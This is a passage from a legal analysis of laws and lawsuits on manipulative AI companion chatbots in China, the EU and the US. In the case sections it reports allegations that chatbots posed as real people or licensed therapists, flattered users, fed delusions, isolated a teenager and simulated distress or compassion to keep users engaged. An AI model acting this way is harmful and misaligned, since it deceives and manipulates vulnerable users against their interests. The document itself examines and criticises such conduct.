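Another clause in Article 8 concerns chatbots that pander to users excessively, make them dependent and damage their real relationships. Translations differ on how these parts fit together. Economic Information Daily joins them with "or", so any one of them would be a breach, and a flattering chatbot could break the rules without making anybody dependent. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, presents them as a sequence in which pandering causes dependence and harms relationships. Under that reading,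 an authority has to prove a chain of effects much like the EU's.

The draft was even vaguer than the final text. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* reports that it prohibited inducing unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps". The draft also banned false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. The final text omits both phrases.

The more useful provisions for a developer are the concrete duties:

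- **Time.** After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user how long they have been on it.
- **Dependence.** If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, a pop-up or similar notice must say that the content comes from an AI.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.
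- **Minors.** Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives.
- **Crises.** If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

A developer can test nearly all of this before release, although the rules don't define signs of dependence. The final version's duty to let users leave protects more people than the draft's, which covered only "emotional companionship services", a term the draft didn't define.

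The uncertainty is mostly about which products the rules cover. The draft could have applied to nearly every chatbot. The final text covers only services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and excludes customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* calls the new scope narrower but clearer. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, still finds "sustained emotional interaction" unclear. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services"; Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes a general definition followed by a list of examples, and taking users' mental state into account when deciding who is vulnerable.

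Chinese authorities often leave such definitions to technical standards. Their 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" without explaining how to measure this, and a standards committee later set out how to test training data and output. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal for the new rules by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on that committee. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". This would turn much of the vague legal standard into a specific rule, though it is unclear how to apply the first criterion to a language model, which has no separate function for recognising emotions. In late July 2026 the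 deputy director of a Chinese standards institute was still calling for technical standards to support the rules.

ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created characters from their chatbots Doubao and Qwen before China's rules on AI companions took effect, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports the same of Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao. According to Just Security, the three companies removed custom personas and left their general assistants alone. Users lost harmless characters along with manipulative ones. The companies may have been unsure what the rules allowed, or they may have found compliance too expensive, since a provider must assess a service's safety before launch.

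The fines are tiny compared with the EU's. They range from RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000, and reach RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also shut a service down, which is a much stronger threat.

### A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay

Suppose a lonely forty-year-old man tells his companion chatbot that he is going to bed. It answers that it will be miserable without him and begs him not to go, and he stays another hour. Whether this is legal depends on where he lives and, in some places, on his age.

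| Law | Is the plea forbidden if the user is forty? | If the user is fifteen? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1) | Only if significant harm is reasonably likely | Same, but easier to prove under Article 5(1)(b) |
| Texas, HB 149 | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | No, but the chatbot must suggest breaks |
| New York | No | No |
| Washington, from January 2027 | No, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | Yes, if the operator knows the user's age or directs the chatbot to minors, and lacks reasonable measures |
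| Oregon, from January 2027 | No | Yes |
| China | Probably | Yes |

In the EU, the plea probably counts as a manipulative technique, and the man changed his behaviour because of it. But an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm. The plea could become illegal if the chatbot repeats it every night and its users are likely to become seriously ill or dependent as a result. A provider therefore can't tell from the message alone whether it is legal.

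Texas law is the clearest. Staying in a conversation is not self-harm, violence or crime, so the company could deliberately design the chatbot to plead with the man to stay. California and New York would let him stay as long as he likes if the chatbot meets their rules on disclosure and suicide.

Washington's Act specifically names "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" in response to a user who wants to end a conversation. No one has to show that the user was harmed. But the provision generally doesn't protect adults, even those who are more isolated than most teenagers.

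If a chatbot begs a user to stay after he says "I'm going to bed", China's duty to let users leave is the only one of these rules that is likely to protect him without proof of harm. It is somewhat unclear whether that phrase counts as asking to leave, since the Chinese rules mention buttons, voice control and keywords. A brief goodnight from the chatbot would hardly obstruct him, but begging him to stay is an attempt to obstruct him. If the chatbot pleads before he has mentioned leaving, the duty doesn't apply, and an authority would have to rely on the vague bans in Article 8.

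A precise list of techniques can miss a slightly altered chatbot. Suppose it answers "I'm going to bed" by starting a gripping story, without simulating distress. The man, or a fifteen-year-old, might stay just as long. Washington's clause on simulated distress would no longer apply, and an authority would have to argue that the story discourages breaks or that the word "including" means the law also covers unlisted techniques. China's rule would still apply if the story kept the user from leaving, because the rule covers any continued interaction that obstructs the exit. In the EU, the result would again depend on the harm, and a good story would be harder to prove manipulative than simulated distress.

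## What have lawsuits over chatbots in the United States decided?

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI, and most state laws on companion chatbots protect only minors from manipulation. People who blame a chatbot for harm therefore sue under older laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices. Their lawsuits contain serious allegations and have led to at least five settlements, but few rulings. No American court appears to have decided, after hearing evidence, whether a chatbot unlawfully manipulated anyone.

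### The older laws

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, such as a bad design or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, a court can hold a company liable without proof of negligence or ill intent, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Courts developed this law for objects such as cars and water heaters, so a plaintiff must first establish that a chatbot is a product.

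A company is liable for negligence if it owed people a duty of care, fell short of it and injured someone as a result. The plaintiff has to prove carelessness, but not that the chatbot is a product.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their decisions. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

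1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

"Substantial injury" is the nearest American equivalent of the EU's "significant harm", but it covers different cases. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. A chatbot that manipulates a million users into spending five dollars each could therefore be unfair, although the same loss in euros probably falls below the EU threshold. But under the FTC statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A companion chatbot that makes adults dependent and unhappy, without costing them much money or endangering their health, would be a difficult case for the FTC.

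None of these laws has a separate category for manipulation, so a plaintiff's lawyer has to argue that a chatbot's flattery was a design defect, a careless choice or part of a deception.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to fictional characters, and he mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

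The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises what she alleged:

- Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed dots as if they were typing. When users asked, many insisted that they were real people.
- Some characters presented themselves as licensed therapists.
- One character asked Sewell to stay faithful to it and ignore the romantic interest of other women.
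- The app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.
- The company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data.

According to the complaint, he became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the companies' request to dismiss the case. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim, so she did not decide whether the app manipulated Sewell.

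| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Could proceed | The app is a product so far as the claims concern its design |
| Negligence | Could proceed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Deceptive practices | Could proceed | Characters allegedly claimed to be real, and Sewell believed them |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not "outrageous" in the legal sense, and his mother was neither its target nor present |

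The product ruling depends on a distinction between the app's design and the ideas or expressions within it. The judge counted the human mannerisms and missing age checks as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, interprets the ruling as treating the app as a product without holding that it is one. The judge's wording is firmer, but it applies only to the claims about design.

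The character's request for faithfulness is hard to classify. It looks like a design choice if the company trained its model to be possessive because possessive characters keep users talking, but it looks more like dialogue in a novel if the model picked this up from romantic fiction. The word "purposefully" in the EU's prohibition raises much the same problem, and training records would be useful evidence in both the United States and the EU.

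The deceptive-practices ruling is the closest to a ruling on manipulation. Judge Conway accepted that Garcia had properly alleged two deceptions, that characters were presented as real people and that some were presented as licensed therapists. But only the first could support the claim, because this Florida law requires a private plaintiff to show that the deception caused harm, and the complaint never alleged that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed. The EU ban doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed, but significant harm must be reasonably likely.

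The emotional distress claim failed, although it sounds even closer to manipulation. The judge noted that "outrageous" conduct under Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and everything in this case happened through a screen. The same reasoning would defeat most such claims about chatbots in Florida, even if the user himself sued.

Character Technologies' broadest defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars every claim. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why a language model's words are expressive. She also cited a 2024 Supreme Court case on content moderation, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional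 protection might differ where a language model makes the moderation choices.

The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, arguing in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI output must have First Amendment protection, like expression created with any other tool. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court considered the question. The district court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms.

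### Private suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he told it about his mental health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

Many more suits followed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge can handle them all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the people who died were adults, whom the manipulation rules in Washington and Oregon would not have protected.

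The allegations about manipulation fall into three groups:

- **Flattery.** A woman whose former boyfriend harassed her alleges that OpenAI designed its model GPT-4o "to never say no", and that it validated his delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her complaint, filed under the name Doe.
- **Worsening dependence or illness.** The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).
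- **Discouraging outside help.** This is the Raines' claim about isolation.

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. That test could work fairly well for flattery, since customers presumably expect a chatbot to be polite, and perhaps to compliment a mediocre poem, but not to agree that strangers are plotting against them.

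OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It told the court that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The referrals are good evidence for OpenAI, but they don't fully answer the claim about isolation. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line and, in the same conversation, suggest to a user that nobody at home understands him, so a jury would have to read the conversations as a whole.

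In a separate case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company. No ruling on these arguments appears to be public.

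The known rulings in the OpenAI cases are procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge let *Lyons* continue alongside a similar case in state court. *Lyons* concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The judge decided only that the state case might not resolve everything, Courthouse News reported. The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's former boyfriend blocked and to hand over his chat logs. This emergency order did not settle whether GPT-4o's design was unlawful.

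### Suits by the states

In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, bringing a case against Character Technologies based partly on Character.AI's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes claims under product liability and deceptive trade practices law. Florida's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing serious risks from users.

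On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Their claims are closer to manipulation than Florida's. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). ChatGPT also allegedly simulates compassion so that people spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

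OpenAI responded that it has built parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that no system can be perfect. That response addresses the risk to teenagers better than it addresses the complaint that the chatbot is designed to be agreeable, which concerns users of every age.

The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. This is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare the company's public statements with its internal documents. But developers would learn little about manipulation from a ruling on this claim alone. If the only violation was calling the product safe, a company could comply by describing the risks honestly, without removing the flattery. A ruling that the design itself was unfair would matter much more.

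| Case | What the plaintiff alleges about manipulation | What a judge has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Human-like characters made a teenager dependent | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
| *Raine* | ChatGPT isolated a teenager from his family | No known ruling on the merits |
| *Lyons* | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother | The case need not wait for a state case |
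| *Doe* | GPT-4o validated a harasser's delusions | His account must stay blocked for now |
| Florida | OpenAI deceived users about ChatGPT's nature and dangers | No known ruling on the merits |
| Eight states | ChatGPT wins users' trust and abuses it | No known ruling on the merits |

Each of the eight cases is in a different court under a different consumer law, so the judges may disagree. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates. Such an order could be detailed enough to work like a rule, but it would bind only OpenAI.

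### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots within 45 days. The questions covered advertising, safety and data handling. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so the inquiry does not imply that any of the companies broke the law.

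No enforcement case against a companion chatbot appears to have followed, although the FTC had a detailed complaint. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* describes chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed therapists, gave invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. These would be relatively easy deception cases, since anyone can check whether a licence number is real.

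Government policy may explain some of the inaction. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and make sure its investigations do not "unduly burden AI innovation", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

The FTC's case against Amazon is a better guide to how the agency treats manipulative interfaces. The FTC alleged that Amazon had tricked millions of people into subscribing to Prime and made it hard to cancel, with a process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The case relied partly on a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting payment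 details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds.

Under the settlement, Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime, and the button may not say "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The FTC therefore objects to wording that makes people feel foolish for refusing, at least when they are about to pay. A companion chatbot that begs users not to cancel their subscriptions would be a natural next target, particularly if they had to argue with it first.

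The comparison is weaker when the user only wants to go to bed. He isn't cancelling a payment, so the subscription law doesn't apply, and the FTC would have to prove deception or unfairness. The company could answer that he can avoid the injury by closing the app. The FTC might reply that the chatbot exploits people who find this unusually hard, citing its 1980 statement, which lists undue influence over highly susceptible consumers among the practices that can be unfair.

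### Why so few precedents

A settlement is a contract that ends the parties' dispute without deciding who was right, so it leaves other courts no ruling to follow. When the terms are secret, as they seem to be in *Garcia*, developers also can't see which design changes satisfied the plaintiff.

The ruling that came before the settlement in *Garcia* is public, and other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive. But a federal trial court's decision doesn't bind them, and she left the speech question open. An appeals court could have resolved more, though only the Florida Supreme Court can definitively decide whether an app is a product under Florida law.

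Settlements probably also distort the record, because a company has most reason to settle when the facts are terrible or an early ruling has gone against it, and most reason to fight when it expects to win. OpenAI fought *Walters*, a defamation case in Georgia over a story ChatGPT had made up about a radio host being an embezzler, and won in May 2025 without a trial. The judge found, among other things, that the statement was not defamatory in context and that the host could not show negligence. So one of the few final rulings on harmful chatbot output favours the developer, and it concerns a false statement that nobody believed.

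The closest thing to a final result on addictive design comes from social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner describes a ruling against Meta that distinguishes harm caused by a platform's content from harm caused by its design features, much as Judge Conway did. Meta expected to win on appeal, but by October 2026 it had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). If the settlement also ends the appeals, higher courts will again have had no chance to rule.

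Lawsuits can still change products without setting precedents. An article from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU) cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and predicts that companies will restrict what their models say to reduce their legal risk. Character.AI has already stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. A developer that reacts to the cost of being sued without knowing what is illegal may block harmless conversations or allow harmful ones that nobody has sued over yet.

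### If a chatbot's output is protected speech

Courts will eventually have to answer the question that Judge Conway left open. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute argues that the First Amendment would probably defeat most injury claims over what a chatbot wrote, including negligence claims, unless the words amounted to unlawful incitement. Incitement is speech that is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it, so months of flattery would hardly qualify.

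A ban on manipulative output would also be hard to defend. When a law restricts speech because of what it says, the government normally has to show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. Laws rarely pass this test. The ban is likely to face it, because an official has to read a message to know whether the ban applies. Legislators would have more success with a law that targets something other than the message. Another AEI article describes a milder test for such laws, which gives well-designed regulation "a meaningful chance of survival".

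A ban on manipulative AI would be most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge where it prohibits manipulating adults with true statements. False or misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so a state could probably still punish a company whose chatbot sells therapy by claiming a licence it doesn't have. Limits on features such as autoplay or unpredictable rewards might also survive as rules about design.

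In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart. Novels, films and sermons also affect people's emotions, and the law does not hold their authors liable when somebody reacts badly. In the same article, a lawyer named Branum warns that if chatbot output were not protected as speech, a government could dictate what chatbots say on political questions such as gender and marriage. She compares chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011.

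Branum's warning is a strong reason to protect chatbots' political statements, but it doesn't follow that everything a chatbot says deserves the same protection. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can detect that a user is lonely and adapt its replies to keep him from going to bed, and its developer may have rewarded it in training for long conversations. A court could protect the conversation and still treat that reward as a design choice for which the developer is responsible.

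An American ban would have a better chance in court if it applied only where serious harm was likely, because the government would have a stronger interest to justify it and would restrict less speech. The EU's requirement of significant harm, which makes Article 5(1)(a) so hard to apply to chatbots, is therefore one of the features American legislators would have most reason to copy.

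## Can a developer be punished under a ban this vague?

In the EU, a developer can probably be punished under a ban this vague. European courts accept considerable vagueness in laws that punish companies, provided a careful business with good lawyers could have seen the risk. American courts are stricter. Since December 2025 they have blocked, or kept blocked, parts of three state laws on harmful online design because the wording was too vague. Some of that wording resembles Article 5(1)(a).

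### A supermarket manager and his vitamin C

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not offences when they committed them. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places the same limit on EU institutions, and on member states when they apply EU law. The European Court of Human Rights infers from Article 7 that the law must define offences clearly, and that courts may not extend offences by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused.

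The European Court of Human Rights' *Cantoni v. France* (1996) shows how much clarity this requires. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens, France, that sold vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, antiseptic alcohol and mineral supplements. French law let only pharmacists sell medicinal products, which included anything "presented for treating or preventing disease". Local pharmacists instigated a prosecution in 1988, and a court fined him 10,000 francs.

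Cantoni had good reason to call the definition unclear. French appeal courts disagreed about whether vitamin C met it, and the Douai court had ruled both ways within a year. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the Court did, agreed with him by fifteen votes to nine.

The Court unanimously rejected his complaint. It accepted that laws often have to use general categories, and that doubt about borderline cases is tolerable if the law is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". It also expected a professional to take special care and to get legal advice if necessary. The Court said the decisive point was that France's highest court had ruled against the sellers of such products every time since at least 1957.

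Most of this favours an authority enforcing Article 5(1)(a). A company that can train a language model can also afford lawyers. Nearly all chatbot conversations are plainly lawful because they do nobody significant harm, so the ban is clear in the large majority of cases. The developer of a companion app can't defend itself by showing that its own product is always near the borderline, because the test concerns the law as a whole.

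The developer's best argument is that no court has yet ruled on Article 5(1)(a), whereas Cantoni's lawyers could have read three decades of consistent rulings. The difference is real, but it can't excuse every first offender, or no new law could ever be enforced. It should matter most where the conduct is far from the Commission's examples. A provider could hardly claim surprise if its chatbot encourages self-harm, but would have a much stronger case if the chatbot makes adults spend too many evenings at home.

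### Is an administrative fine a criminal penalty?

Cantoni's conviction was criminal, while fines under the AI Act are administrative. The European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005) suggests that this makes little difference. Several makers of district heating pipes had run a cartel, and the European Commission calculated their fines by a method it had published only after the infringements. Under the competition regulation of the time, such fines were not criminal, but the Court held that the principle behind Article 7 still applied to them.

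Under the judgment, courts may clarify an offence gradually, but Article 7 may prevent them from applying a new interpretation to past conduct if that interpretation was not reasonably foreseeable at the time. A change in the Commission's published enforcement policy can raise the same problem. The pipe makers still lost, because any company should have known that the Commission could raise the level of fines.

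The European Court of Human Rights applies its own test for whether a penalty is criminal, based on the offence's label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), it treated a EUR 6 million competition fine as criminal. A fine of up to 7% of turnover, meant to punish and deter, would very probably count as criminal too. But the court has also said that some criminal-law guarantees apply less strictly outside the traditional core of criminal law, so a chatbot company may not get all the protections that someone charged with burglary would.

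An order to change a chatbot or withdraw it from the market is meant to prevent harm rather than punish. An authority could therefore probably order a company to remove a feature based on a new reading of the ban, even if that reading was too surprising to justify a fine for past conduct.

### Can a developer rely on the Guidelines?

Suppose a provider follows the Commission's Guidelines closely and builds a companion chatbot that makes some adults dependent but does them no other harm. Three years later, the Court of Justice holds that dependence alone is significant harm. The Court's interpretations normally apply from the date the law took effect, not the date of the judgment. Maciejewski and Theilen note in *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction between National Law and EU Law* that the Court limits this retroactive effect only in exceptional circumstances, and that the practice "sits uneasily"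 with its case law on legitimate expectations.

How much the Guidelines help a provider depends on who brings the case. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which wrote them. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the European Court of Justice held that an institution that publishes guidelines limits its own discretion, and that departing from them may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. But the guidelines in that case concerned the size of fines, which the Commission has wide discretion to set. It has no comparable discretion over what the AI Act prohibits, and it can't make an illegal product legal by describing it as acceptable. The judgment therefore gives the provider a better argument against the fine than against the finding of a breach.

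A national authority did not write the Guidelines, so it has not limited its own discretion in the same way.

In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case about Austrian freight companies, the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape a fine merely because its lawyers or a national competition authority's decision led it to believe its conduct was lawful. Guidelines from the Commission carry more weight than a lawyer's letter, but following them doesn't guarantee that a developer will escape a fine. Their most realistic use is to reduce or avoid a penalty, since Article 99 of the AI Act takes into account whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. A company that documented how it applied the Guidelines would have good evidence that any infringement was neither.

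A provider claiming reliance must also point to specific guidance. The Commission's Guidelines don't define where permitted engagement ends and "unhealthy attachment" begins, so a provider can't show that it relied on them for that boundary.

### The American test

American courts can refuse to enforce a law that is "void for vagueness". The test comes from *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which the Western District of Arkansas quoted at length in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025). A law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also give officials explicit standards, so that they cannot enforce it arbitrarily.

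Grayned lost his vagueness challenge. He had demonstrated outside an Illinois high school, and the Supreme Court upheld a local ban on noise that tended to disturb classes because the school setting made the ban's meaning clear enough. The vagueness test has never required perfect precision. It is looser for business regulation and civil penalties, and stricter for criminal penalties and laws that might inhibit free speech. Laws about what people see and read online usually face the stricter version, so a chatbot law probably would too.

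Companies can also often challenge a law earlier in the United States than in Europe. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, often challenges state laws before anyone has enforced them. If a judge finds that NetChoice will probably win, the judge can block the law until the case ends. European companies can argue that an EU law is invalid, but usually only once an authority applies it to them.

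### California's ban on dark patterns

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022 to protect children online. One clause forbids businesses from using dark patterns to lead children to give away more personal information than a service needs, forgo privacy protections, or do something "materially detrimental" to their own health or well-being. The last part applies only if the business is aware of the detriment or "has reason to know" of it. Penalties reach $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

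NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a federal court blocked all of it in 2023. The Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order in 2024, and the lower court then blocked the whole law again. On 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second order too. It kept the dark patterns clause and four restrictions on the use of children's data blocked because they were probably too vague.

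The Act defines a "dark pattern" as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", which is similar to material distortion in the AI Act. The clause still failed because it left unclear which harms counted. California offered clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child to an abuser. The judges answered that the difficult cases were sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the law gave businesses no way to tell which of these were "material".

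Two further points in the ruling matter for manipulative AI:

- **One child.** The clause refers to "the child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable if any one of them reacted badly.
- **Knowledge.** The words "has reason to know" did not help. A company can't know that it is causing material harm if nobody can say what material harm is.

The court also rejected California's attempt to use family law to define "best interests of children", a phrase in the data restrictions. A family judge applies that standard to one child after hearing the evidence, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its product. Chatbot providers face much the same problem when the Guidelines let authorities consider how a particular user would react.

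The ruling is preliminary, and the case has returned to the district court, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). No later decision on the dark patterns clause appears to be public. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) warns that other states' design codes use the same terms and are open to the same challenge. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, says in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms.

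EPIC also thinks California could delete the vague words and keep the ban on manipulation. That looks feasible, since the parts of the clause about personal information and privacy settings don't depend on "materially detrimental". Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, likewise treats the ruling as advice on drafting. She filed a brief for the advocacy group Common Sense Media in support of the law, so she has a reason to be optimistic.

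### Two laws from Arkansas

Arkansas tried to avoid vagueness by listing the harms it meant. Its Act 901 of 2025 forbids social media platforms to use a design, algorithm or feature that they know, or should know, causes a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. These harms are far more specific than "significant harm", but the federal court for the Western District of Arkansas blocked the provision in December 2025, partly because it was probably void for vagueness.

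The judge objected that the law named results without describing any conduct. A platform can't tell which of its features will cause an eating disorder in some unknown user, so it has no standard to follow. He compared the law to an old Cincinnati ordinance against groups that annoyed passers-by on the pavement. Everybody knows what "annoying" means, but people differ in what annoys them.

Another part of Act 901 passed the vagueness test. It penalises platforms that knowingly and wilfully promote self-harm or suicide content to a minor who then attempts suicide. It describes both the content and what the platform does with it, and requires a guilty state of mind.

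In April 2026 the same court blocked Arkansas's Act 900, which comes even closer to addressing companion chatbots. It required platforms to avoid practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, including through "online bots that appear human". *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge found this vaguer than Act 901. It covered addiction to things other than the platform, and a company could be liable if even one child developed an addiction that the company could not have foreseen with reasonable care. Goldman, a long-standing critic of such laws, welcomes the result but thinks an appeals court may not accept all of the reasoning.

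A law that names specific features has done better in court. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors without parental consent and regulates certain default settings. In September 2025, most of it survived a free-speech challenge in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a separate case with the same name. In August 2026, a judge again refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). These rulings concern speech more than vagueness, but it surely helped that a company knows whether its feed is personalised.

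If an American state copied Article 5(1)(a), as the first Texas bill did, the requirement of significant harm would therefore help the law survive a free-speech challenge but expose it to a vagueness challenge unless legislators explained what "significant" means. Washington's list of manipulative techniques is less open to a vagueness challenge, because a developer can recognise most of the techniques in a transcript. It is more open to a free-speech challenge, because the law applies to particular messages whether or not they cause serious harm.

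### What vague and precise bans cost

A law can be clear enough to survive a court challenge and still be badly designed. Critics argue that vague bans deter lawful products. Suppose a feature would earn a company EUR 1 million, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that an authority will call it manipulative and impose a fine of EUR 100 million. The expected fine is EUR 2 million, so the company drops the feature even though it is almost certainly legal. Users lose something useful, and nobody finds out whether the ban covered it.

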